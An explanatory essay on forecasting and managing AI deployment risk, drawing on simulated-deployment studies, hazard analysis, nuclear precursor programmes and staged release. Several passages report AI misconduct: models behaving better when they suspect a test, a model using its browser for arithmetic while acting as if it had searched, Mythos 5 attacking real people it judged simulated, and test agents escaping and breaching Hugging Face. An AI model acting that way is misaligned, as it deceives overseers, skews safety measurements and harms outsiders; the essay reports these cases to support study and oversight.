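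Schwarzer and Niekum found this weakness with real users' messages. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tested. In one case, chosen for its large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the result for 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. The increase in scale was only eightfold, so extrapolating too far can't be the main explanation.

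If a model's behaviour on common questions reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, a better forecasting formula won't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model so that its rare failures fit the forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large stand-in for real use, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecasting error. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error by a factor of about 60 and also lowered the worst-case risk. The models were small, and the best results came from artificial tasks. A developer would also presumably need a training set large enough to include some of the rare inputs, and would still have difficulty knowing what those are.

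### Rerunning old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more relevant by using real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a user message. An unreleased model wrote the next reply. Other models then checked the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and counted how often each known kind occurred. The researchers used these counts as forecasts, which they could compare with the real rates after release.

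They tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, mostly looking back at models already in service. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates.

They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual test of disallowed content, made up of real prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. When the true rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. The usual test was right 54 percent of the time, little better than chance. Difficult prompts can reveal whether a model can fail, but an ordinary sample was much better for forecasting how often it would.

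The simulation's forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the actual rates. For GPT-5.4, however, they were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. That assumption was hard to beat because many of the rates had barely changed. Among the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the assumption for eight.

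The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, OpenAI's term for when the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true figure was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

Williams and colleagues then used GPT-5.4 to rerun conversations it had held after its release. The model and the conversations were now the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in the rates had to come from the test set-up. The set-up caused the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that their software for generating replies differed from the software ChatGPT uses, and they say they have since dealt with this. Developers can rarely measure how much a test's lack of realism matters,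 and OpenAI could do so only because GPT-5.4 was already in service.

The method may find misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their automatic search would have caught it before release. This is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. A problem as widespread as the flattery of April 2025 should be even easier to catch, provided that the model reading the replies classifies flattery as a fault.

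Simulations can miss rare failures. One of a million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues set out to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that affect at least 0.003 percent of traffic. In a service with 3 billion messages a day, something just below that threshold could happen almost 90,000 times a day. The researchers suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for this afterwards, but that works only if the old conversations include the conditions that lead to the failure, which they can't if it involves a tool the old model didn't have.

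Outside researchers can run a rougher version of this method. When Williams and colleagues replaced recent private conversations with WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. That error is surprisingly small for such old data, although nobody has shown that the method would work as well for agents.

### Simulating the tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return, and a stored conversation with an old model doesn't contain the tools' responses to commands that only a new model gives. Testers could connect the new model to live systems, but then it might cause the harm they were trying to forecast.

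Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, using a judge model to tell real continuations from simulated ones. At first, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. They then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it was on the day of the session, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

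Companies already use simpler versions. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the bank Nubank tests customer-service agents against simulated customers and tools that return made-up data. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught ordinary faults: failed tool calls and a server set up without the component that reads tool calls. Nubank still bases release decisions on results with real customers.

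Even a convincing simulation can hide the most important faults, because a simulated tool responds as its makers expect or as the real tool responded before. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a flaw in a real service. A simulation of that service would not have had the flaw unless someone had already known to include it.

### Models that recognise tests

An AI model can detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result, which would make its test record better than its record in use.

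Williams and colleagues gave copies of GPT-5.2 the full record of various sessions and asked whether each one was a test. The copies identified at least 98.9 percent of the sessions from ordinary evaluations, and mistook about 5 percent of real conversations for tests. They often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations they mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The copies labelled rerun conversations as tests at close to the rate for real ones, which is another advantage of using reruns.

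The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, warned in December 2026 that models were becoming harder to oversee (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

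Considering the possibility is not the same as acting on it. A model that wonders about tests all the time, in real use as well, might behave the same everywhere. But suppose a model misbehaves in one real task in 10,000, and only one in 100,000 when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 percent of test runs and never in real use, testers will measure a rate of

0.96 × 0.00001 + 0.04 × 0.0001 = 0.0000136

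or about one in 74,000, which is seven times too low. Running more tests would only make them more confident in the wrong number.

Developers know little about how large this effect is. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) quotes Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which used tools for reading the model's internal activity. In 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice, compared with 36 percent for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic reports hardly anything about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so readers can't correct the other results for this effect.

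Models also mistake real situations for tests. During one of AISI's security tests in July 2026, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They therefore recommend that testers take bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it believes nothing is real. A model that behaves badly whenever it thinks it is being tested will eventually do so in a real situation that it mistakes for a test.

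### Hazard analysis

Forecasts and reruns start from past use, so they are weakest when a system gets a new tool or a new job. Hazard analysis starts from the design, so engineers can do it before anyone has used the system. One method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), comes from Nancy Leveson, who ran the experiment with John Knight on 27 versions of a program. STPA treats safety as a matter of control. Analysts ask how each person or machine that directs part of a system might give that part an unsafe instruction.

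For the shop whose chatbot can issue refunds, the analysts begin with losses, the outcomes the shop wants to avoid, such as losing money or failing to pay a customer what it owes. They then list hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. One hazard is that the shop pays a refund it doesn't owe.

Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives instructions and what information comes back. The manager writes the chatbot's standing instructions, the chatbot orders refunds, and the payment system carries them out and sends the chatbot a confirmation. The manager gets only a weekly summary and so can't correct anything for up to a week.

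The analysts then go through each instruction and ask when it would be unsafe. STPA has four standard prompts for this.

| How an instruction can be unsafe | Example for "issue a refund" |
|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give it when it should | The chatbot refuses a customer who returned a faulty kettle in time |
| The controller gives it when it shouldn't | The chatbot refunds an order that it has already refunded |
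| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The chatbot refunds a purchase before the warehouse has received it |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | The chatbot stops a series of part-refunds before the last one |

Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that could lead to each unsafe instruction. For the double refund, suppose the payment system is slow on a busy evening. It pays the refund, but its confirmation takes two minutes to arrive. After one minute, the chatbot treats the payment as failed and orders it again. The customer gets the money twice, even though the payment system is working and the chatbot is following a sensible rule about failed payments.

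In a more traditional analysis, analysts go through the parts of a system and consider what would happen if each one broke. They would find that the payment system could crash, but they could easily miss the double refund, because nothing breaks. STPA leads analysts to the double refund by making them ask what assumptions about the payment the chatbot is acting on and how those could come to be wrong. The same question would have been useful at Three Mile Island, where the operators trusted a misleading valve light.

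The shop can prevent double refunds by having the payment system reject any refund that would bring the total refunded above what the customer paid. This works whatever caused the second refund order, including causes the analysts never thought of, such as a customer talking the chatbot into paying again. It also adds very little complexity.

### Leveson's objection to Perrow

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) agree with Perrow that interactive complexity and tight coupling make a system more dangerous, but disagree that they make accidents inevitable. They describe Perrow as reasoning that every attempt to make such a system safer adds parts, which make it more complex and cause new accidents.

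They think this is true of redundancy and other added protective devices. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. But many other safety measures make a system simpler or leave it no more complex. Engineers can replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or give two cables different connectors so that nobody can swap them.

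Designers can also loosen the coupling between parts of a system. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors, limit how the sectors affect each other, and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Dulac and colleagues add that a designer doesn't have to foresee every cause of an accident to reduce the harm. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats even if no one knows why it might sink.

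This disagreement is fairly small, because Perrow's claim is about systems that stay complex and tightly coupled, and Dulac and colleagues mostly propose making them less so. They acknowledge that engineers build complex, tightly coupled systems because these often do more and do it more efficiently. But they think simpler designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, and that society has to decide how much risk to accept for the added capability and efficiency. Where a simpler design is available, as with the refunds, they are clearly right. Whether simpler designs are usually enough is harder to assess, because they don't count how often engineers have achieved the same goals with them.

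The Space Shuttle's history suggests that designing out hazards can be very difficult. Foam had been breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank for two decades, and NASA still didn't fully understand why or how to stop it. At any time, more than 3,000 of the shuttle's roughly 4,000 most critical components had a waiver, which allowed it to fly even though a possible problem had not been completely resolved. Designing out a hazard requires knowing how the system behaves, and for a new technology some of that knowledge comes only from operating it.

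A developer can strictly limit what an AI agent is able to do without needing to understand the model. But each limit also makes the agent less useful, and nobody yet knows how to break a large neural network into simple parts whose effects on one another are easy to see.

### What a hazard analysis misses

STPA does not produce failure rates. The analysts can show that a double refund is possible, but not whether it will happen every evening or once in ten years. The analysis of a large system can produce hundreds of scenarios, and somebody has to decide which ones deserve attention, usually with little data.

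Hazard analysis explains less about a neural network than about ordinary software. For almost any instruction, an analyst can write that a chatbot might misunderstand the situation. That is true, but it doesn't identify which messages would cause the misunderstanding, so analysts still need tests to find them.

A hazard analysis can be no more complete than the control diagram it is based on. A diagram of OpenAI's July 2026 test would have shown a line from the testing software to each agent but none between the agents, because nobody had planned for agents to take assignments from one another.

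Hazard analysis can also miss mistaken beliefs about how a part behaves. An analysis of the Comet would surely have listed a ruptured cabin as a hazard and metal fatigue as a possible cause, but the engineers would then have cited their fatigue test and considered the hazard addressed.

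## How near misses can stand in for accidents

Parts of a dangerous combination occur far more often than the whole, so engineers can sometimes learn about it before it causes an accident. If a failure of the shop's chatbot requires three conditions at once, each present in 1 percent of sessions, it happens about once every 2.7 years. Exactly two of the three conditions coincide in about 3 sessions in 10,000 (3 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99), or once every three or four days. The shop will have about 300 of these near misses for each failure.

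The shop can use near misses to estimate how often the failure will happen. If the failure requires conditions A, B and C, and A and B coincide in one session in 10,000 while C is present in one in 100, the estimate is one failure in a million sessions. A few months of records are enough for this. But the estimate will be much too low if C is more likely when A and B are present, as in a breakdown of the payment system. Staff also have to keep records of sessions that ended well and know which conditions to look for.

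### From an event to a probability

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has made such estimates since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. Plants must report certain faults and shutdowns. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024), analysts screen 100 to 200 reports a year, set aside about 85 percent, and study the rest, often with a computer model of the plant.

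The model contains the known sequences of failures that could damage the reactor core, with a probability for each step. Analysts treat the failures that occurred as certain and leave the other steps at their usual probabilities. The result is the conditional probability of core damage, the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the core.

As an invented example, suppose a plant loses its outside electricity supply while one of its two emergency generators is broken. The core will overheat only if the other generator fails too (a 3 percent chance), a steam-driven pump also fails (5 percent), and the staff don't restore power in time (20 percent):

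0.03 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.0003

The event therefore had a 3 in 10,000 chance of damaging the core. The NRC generally counts an event as a precursor if that chance is at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000.

More often, the outside supply never fails and the staff find the broken generator during a test. Analysts then calculate how much the fault raised the risk while it lasted. If the generator was broken for 90 days, and the plant loses outside power once in 30 years on average, the chance of an outage during those 90 days was about 0.0082. Multiplying that by 0.0003 gives 2.5 in a million. A small part of that risk would have existed even with both generators working, so the increase is about 2.4 in a million, which is enough to make the fault a precursor, though a 30-day fault would fall just short.

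The analysts also look for faults that overlapped. A monthly test may show that one generator had been broken for up to a month, and maintenance records may show that the other was out of service for five days of that month. The plant may then have had no emergency generator for those five days without anyone knowing. This method directly finds combinations of failures that did no harm, but it misses some because plants don't usually have to report the failure of a single backup when there are others.

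### The first study and its critics

In the first study, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979. They examined 529 in detail, found 169 precursors and classed 52 of them as significant. From these they estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years.

Three events account for most of that. The accident at Three Mile Island damaged the reactor's core, so it counts as 1. The NRC puts the conditional probability of core damage at 40 percent for a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which an engineer started by using a candle to look for air leaks. It puts the probability at 30 percent for a 1978 event at Rancho Seco in California, where a dropped light bulb cut the power to many of the instruments. The three events add up to 1.7 accidents in roughly 400 reactor-years,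 or about 4 per 1,000 reactor-years. A count of actual accidents would have included only Three Mile Island.

According to the study's preface, the estimate could be two or three times too low, or ten to a hundred times too high. The industry thought it was thirty times too high, according to a memo from the head of the NRC's research office (Minogue, 1983, *Interim Research Information Letter 136*). The industry's safety institute objected that the study had included irrelevant failures, oversimplified the plants and given operators too little credit for improvising.

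Those objections are reasonable, but two of the institute's other adjustments were weaker. It allowed for repairs plants had made since Three Mile Island, which is fair in a forecast but doesn't change how dangerous the plants were before the repairs. It also added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those years, which would lower any rate. After the reviews, the NRC's contractors reduced their estimate only slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years.

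Sattison (2004) reports in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the estimate for 1980 and 1981 was much lower, at 0.16 per 1,000 reactor-years. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without severe core damage. Even the lowest rate in the 1982 study would have meant about seven cases over that time. Either the study was too pessimistic or the repairs worked, and probably both, but the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

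Minogue considered core-damage frequency the least reliable of the programme's results, because the later steps of a sequence depend more on calculation and less on observation. The ranking of events was easier to defend, and the NRC now uses the programme mainly to rank events and follow trends. *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists ten precursors for 2024 and 74 for the decade, the fewest in any ten years of the programme. Two of the 74 accounted for about 65 percent of the total risk. The report also shows that failures of emergency generators caused 16 precursors in three years, equalling the record, and plants can address such failures without waiting for an accident.

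### Davis-Besse

The near miss that most resembled Three Mile Island happened eighteen months earlier, on 24 September 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Babcock & Wilcox had built both reactors. A false signal cut the water supply to one steam generator, and the rising pressure opened the relief valve on the pressurizer. According to the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, the valve opened and closed nine times and then stuck open. A relay was missing from the valve's control circuit.

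Within six minutes the reactor's cooling water reached boiling point, and the water level in the pressurizer rose to its maximum. The operators cut back the emergency water, as the crew at Three Mile Island would later do. After about 25 minutes they realised that the valve was open, and they closed the backup valve. The reactor was half a year old and running at only 9 percent of full power, so it had much less heat to remove. The shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, later defended the Three Mile Island crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

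The plant's corrective actions were to watch for more false signals, plan some extra alarms and install the missing relay. These all dealt with equipment at Davis-Besse, and operators elsewhere would not have learned from them that a reactor could be losing water even when its pressurizer was full.

Some people did see the wider lesson. Early in 1978, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox called the matter very serious and urged the company to tell its customers to leave the emergency pumps running until pressure and temperature were back to normal, or until other pumps had safely taken over. But the department that dealt with customers worried that operators might then fill the pressurizer completely and damage the pipes. The department asked another one to settle the question, and the company had still not sent the instruction by March 1979. An NRC official had also written about the danger of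 operators misreading the pressurizer's water level, but the NRC didn't warn the plants either.

Abbott, Bickel and Kastenberg (1980), in *Analysis of Feedwater Transient Sequences*, did a calculation afterwards for an NRC advisory committee. They first tried the sequences in the government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study. The results were meaningless because a loss of feedwater opened the relief valve every time in Babcock & Wilcox plants, which the study had left out. They then drew up their own sequence.

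| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| The steam generators lose their water supply | 3 times per reactor-year |
| The relief valve sticks open | 0.03 |
| The backup valve isn't already closed | 0.5 |
| The operators cut back the emergency water | 0.027 |
| They don't close the backup valve in time | 0.125 |

Multiplying these figures gives an expected rate of one accident like Three Mile Island in about 6,600 reactor-years. Leaving out the last step gives one event like Davis-Besse in about 820 reactor-years. Yet both had happened by the time Babcock & Wilcox reactors had run for only about 35 reactor-years.

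The doubtful figure is 0.027, which assumes that three people each have an independent 30 percent chance of making the mistake (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But the three had the same training and followed the same procedure, and Abbott and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure may have been wrong. If following the procedure always leads a crew to cut the flow, the 0.027 becomes 1. The model then predicts an event like Davis-Besse every 22 reactor-years and one like Three Mile Island every 180, which fits what happened much better. The French utility Électricité de France found a similar effect. Its estimate of the probability of the Three Mile Island sequence rose from 3 in 10 million to as much as 6 in 1,000 when it linked the steps through operators' errors.

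In 1977, the Davis-Besse event was useful mainly because it could have corrected the model. The NRC rates the event at one in 1,000, and 19 events from 1974 to 1978 have higher ratings, so someone working down a ranked list in 1978 might not have reached it for months.

### Normalisation of deviance

Near misses can also make people less careful, since an event that ends well may look like proof that the safety margin works. In a 1996 study of the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually accept a departure from the rules as normal because nothing bad has followed.

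Rubber rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas was not supposed to burn them at all, but engineers found burnt rings after several flights. On one flight the damage was a third as deep as the damage needed to make a ring fail in tests. NASA officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that any burning showed something was wrong with the design.

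On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, argued against launching the next morning because the cold might stop the rings from sealing. Managers overruled them, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

Most of those involved had missed a warning in the record of earlier flights. According to the presidential commission on the accident, rings were damaged on four of the 21 launches at 61°F or warmer and on all three colder launches. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all three cold launches would be among the seven with damage was 35 in 2,024, or less than 2 percent. The pattern is clear only when flights without damage are included, but the discussion that evening had concentrated on flights with damage. Some of those had been warm, so temperature didn't seem to matter much.

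In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's idea to AI companies. They describe four causes: pressure to release products, false confidence from earlier successes, warnings that get lost between departments, and overseers who grow too close to the companies. They think all four are present in AI development, and that each model released without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next.

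The argument is plausible, and the missed signs before the Hugging Face incident broadly fit it, but the evidence is limited, as Barkett and colleagues partly acknowledge. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their safety policies, which could mean that standards are slipping or that companies are learning. Barkett and colleagues suggest checking whether companies change their policies after new safety findings or after a competitor's move, but haven't done so. Their three historical cases (Challenger, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX) all ended in disaster, so they can't show how many organisations behaved the same way without an accident.

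The analogy is also weak because deviance can only be judged against a norm. NASA's design allowed no burning, and engineers could measure how far a ring had burned. AI developers often have no written standard for what a model should do in an odd situation, and it can be hard to tell an alarming answer from a strange one. AI developers are also more aware of the danger than NASA was, though Barkett and colleagues doubt that awareness is enough.

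The absence of disaster is some evidence of safety, because a clean record rules out high failure rates, as the zero-failure bound shows. The claim that this inference is logically invalid therefore goes too far. NASA's mistake was to count flights with burnt seals as part of the clean record.

### What AI has instead

The nuclear industry was unusually well placed to start a precursor programme. As Sattison explains, the law already required plants to report faults in a standard form, the NRC had inspectors working permanently at each plant who would notice an omission, and the penalties were severe. The NRC also publishes the results in a searchable database, described in NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*.

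AI also has public databases that are meant to cover near misses. The AI Incident Database accepts cases of harm and near harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes AI incidents, which caused harm, from AI hazards, which could have. But both databases rely heavily on news reports, and journalists seldom hear about near misses such as an AI agent almost deleting a company's records. The databases also don't record how much each system was used, so nobody can calculate failure rates from their entries.

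The new reporting laws mostly cover incidents that cause harm. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Three of the four kinds of incident it lists require actual harm, such as a death or injury after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth, which can be a near miss, occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

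From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will set a shorter reporting deadline of 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered several kinds of near miss, including failed safeguards and models acting without a user's request, if they were clear evidence of a greater risk of serious harm. Later amendments brought the law closer to California's, so it probably covers near misses about as narrowly. Under such definitions, a company could lose control of its agents for days, as OpenAI did in July 2026, and have no clear duty to report it if nobody was hurt.

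Outside evaluators are better placed to see near misses when they work inside AI companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR access much like an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

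In January, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, had criticised the usual arrangements, in which developers can influence what outsiders examine and publish, and grant access through individual contracts that the public rarely sees. The new agreements give evaluators more freedom to publish, but access still depends on a contract with the company, whereas NRC inspectors have legal authority to be in the plant. The evaluators can study near misses as well as harm, but whether outsiders learn of a near miss depends on the agreed scope and on what the evaluators decide to report.

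### Why an AI near miss has no number

Suppose one of these evaluators sees an agent start to delete a customer's records, and a monitoring program stops it just in time. An NRC analyst with a comparable event would look up what else had to go wrong to cause an accident and how likely each step was. The evaluator has no accepted list of the remaining steps and hardly any data on how likely they are.

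Nuclear analysts have one main outcome to calculate, core damage, and a limited number of ways to reach it, whereas AI systems can do harm in many unrelated ways. Nuclear analysts also have failure records for pumps and valves from many similar plants, although these vary a good deal. How often an AI monitor misses a dangerous action depends on which model it is monitoring and what that model is trying to do, and the rate may change with the next release. The monitor may also have the same blind spots as the agent, much as the three operators had the same training.

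The NRC also started without good models. Its first study used two standard sets of sequences, one for each main type of American reactor, and only four kinds of starting event. The programme did not have models of individual plants until its analysis of 1994 events. Sattison describes a compromise that AI developers would also face, between a model so specific that it has too little data behind it and one so general that it reveals little about any particular system.

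A developer could start with an equally crude model of one narrow accident, such as agents escaping from a test. After the alert of 27 June 2026, an engineer at OpenAI might have listed three further steps: the tests continue, the agents find another way out, and they attack an outside company. Giving each step a one in ten chance would have put the chance of all three at one in 1,000, the same rating as Davis-Besse. All three happened within about two weeks. These figures would have been guesses, but writing them down would have shown what to measure first, such as how often staff who correctly trace an alert still let the test continue.

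## How to deploy while the record is short

A developer can't learn everything about a new AI system before anyone uses it, and can't responsibly put an untried system into full use just to find out. The usual compromise is staged release, in which the developer expands the system's use or authority in steps as evidence accumulates.

In 2019, OpenAI released GPT-2, an early model that wrote passages of text, in stages. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, and looked for signs of misuse in between. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues more generally that the company has to test its systems in the real world because it doesn't expect to predict every problem from theory. A passage quoted in the online discussion of Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* adds that steady improvement gives society time to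 adapt and to report on risks and benefits. Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's document very good given its assumptions, but strongly disagrees with several of them, including that progress will bring no abrupt changes.

OpenAI's experience supports part of its case. The company began offering its models to outside developers in June 2020, and about two years later it reported that the ways people misused them were often not the ones it had feared most.

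OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a more recent example. The company gave some of its staff access to a model trained for very long tasks, and they saw failures that its evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new evaluations. It also found that its models forgot instructions during long sessions, so it trained the new one to remember them. It added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of the model's actions and, according to OpenAI, can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI then restored limited access. It reports that improving on the new evaluations also led to safer behaviour in real use.

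This worked because staff could see the failures, few people had access, and OpenAI could withdraw the model and correct it before restoring access. Other cases have lacked at least one of these conditions. ChatGPT's safeguards weakened in long private conversations, where hardly anyone could see it happen. The flattering version of GPT-4o went from a small trial to all users in two days. OpenAI could stop the agents that broke into Hugging Face but couldn't take back the code they had copied. OpenAI also restarted its tests that July before it understood what the agents were using a shared service for.

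Staged release protects people only if it covers every place where a system runs, including tests. OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July, the same day it connected its own tests to the Hugging Face breach. It had been careful about how its staff used one new model while thousands of agents ran with fewer safeguards in a test.

The company has since moved in that direction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argues that developers of the most advanced models should have to document their safety before continuing any training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It says that such documents will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

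### How fast to expand

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how much further use a clean record can justify. They ask how likely a self-driving car is to get through the next stage of use without a mishap. Answering that takes much less evidence than proving the car safe for life.

The assessor starts with a prior confidence, say 80 percent, that the car has no fault that could cause a mishap. One car then drives for a month without a mishap, and the assessor wants to know how much driving to allow next.

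The method makes the worst possible assumption about the remaining 20 percent. A very dangerous car would probably have had a mishap already, and a nearly safe one probably won't have one soon, so the worst case lies in between. Let x be the chance that a faulty car would have got through the first month, and let the next stage contain k times as much driving as the record so far. The chance of a mishap in the next stage is then

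0.2 × x × (1 − xᵏ) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2x)

When k is 3, this peaks at about 10 percent, when x is about 0.61. One clean car-month therefore justifies three more car-months at 90 percent confidence. The paper gives the chance of a mishap as "at most 90%", but its figures imply 10 percent. If the next stage also goes well, the larger record justifies a larger stage after it.

| Month | Cars | Clean car-months so far | Further car-months allowed |
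|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| 3 | 9 | 13 | 39 |

If the fleet then stays at nine cars, the 39 car-months will last 4.3 months. A growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. When k is 5, a year of clean driving justifies five more years if the fleet's size is fixed, but only about a year and a half if the fleet has been growing steadily from nothing and continues to grow.

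The total risk can't exceed 20 percent, however many stages there are, because the assessor is 80 percent confident that the car will never have a mishap. But in the worst case all of that risk falls in the first month, when there is no operating record yet, so that month needs some other protection, such as a human driver ready to take over.

The prior confidence has to come from evidence gathered before the car goes on the road. Bishop and colleagues list laboratory tests, simulated driving, closed tracks, checks on the car's safety monitors and comparisons with similar systems. Nobody could be 80 percent sure that a complicated car has no dangerous faults, so for such a car they instead use 80 percent confidence that it has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres. A car that good would have at most a 1 percent chance of an accident in its first million kilometres, which is small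 enough to ignore.

Prior confidence greatly affects how much further driving a clean record justifies. At 90 percent confidence in the next stage, 100 clean car-months would justify the following amounts.

| Prior confidence that the car has no dangerous fault | Further car-months allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 percent | 4 |
| 26 percent | 20 |
| 52 percent | 50 |
| 67 percent | 100 |
| 80 percent | 300 |
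| 86 percent | 1,000 |
| 89 percent | 10,000 |

In the last row, the assessor was nearly 90 percent confident before the car had moved, so the record has added almost nothing. Some safety engineers object to this kind of argument for that reason. They say that if the prior confidence is weak, the early stages are an experiment on other road users that a few months without a crash don't justify. They would rather expand use when the whole safety argument gets stronger than when the car merely keeps avoiding accidents. Bishop and colleagues' figures at the top of the table support this objection, since a clean record justifies very little there.

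The same calculation suggests that a small trial of a chatbot justifies only a short full release. Suppose a company is 80 percent confident that an update has no serious fault of some particular kind, and gives it to one user in 1,000 for ten days. The update gets as much use in that trial as it would in 14 minutes of full release. If nothing goes wrong, the trial justifies a full release of about 43 minutes.

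Expansion can still be fast. If each stage is three times as large as all the use before it, the total quadruples with each stage, and 11 stages take it from 1,000 sessions to more than 4 billion. At one stage a day, that takes 11 days. But a stage isn't over until the company knows that nothing went wrong in it. OpenAI took eight days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and at eight days a stage, the same expansion would take about three months.

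The method assumes that the system stays the same, or that any change has clearly not made it worse. Both are hard to assume for a chatbot that its developer updates every ten weeks. The method also assumes that early use resembles later use, but a single test car can't visit every region where the fleet will drive. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, show how safety can vary between operating conditions, so a developer should keep a separate record for each important condition. A single mishap removes all the confidence gained so far, because it proves that the car has a fault. Bishop and colleagues think this is reasonable early on, when a safe car should have no accidents, but the method needs extending for a large fleet that is bound to have some.

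### Whether failures leave time to learn

Staged release depends on the early failures being survivable and informative. People who study AI disagree about how long that will be true.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy, because organisations have to change how they work before they can depend on it. Factory owners took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, since they first had to redesign their factories. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are most dangerous, which leaves time to learn from small accidents.

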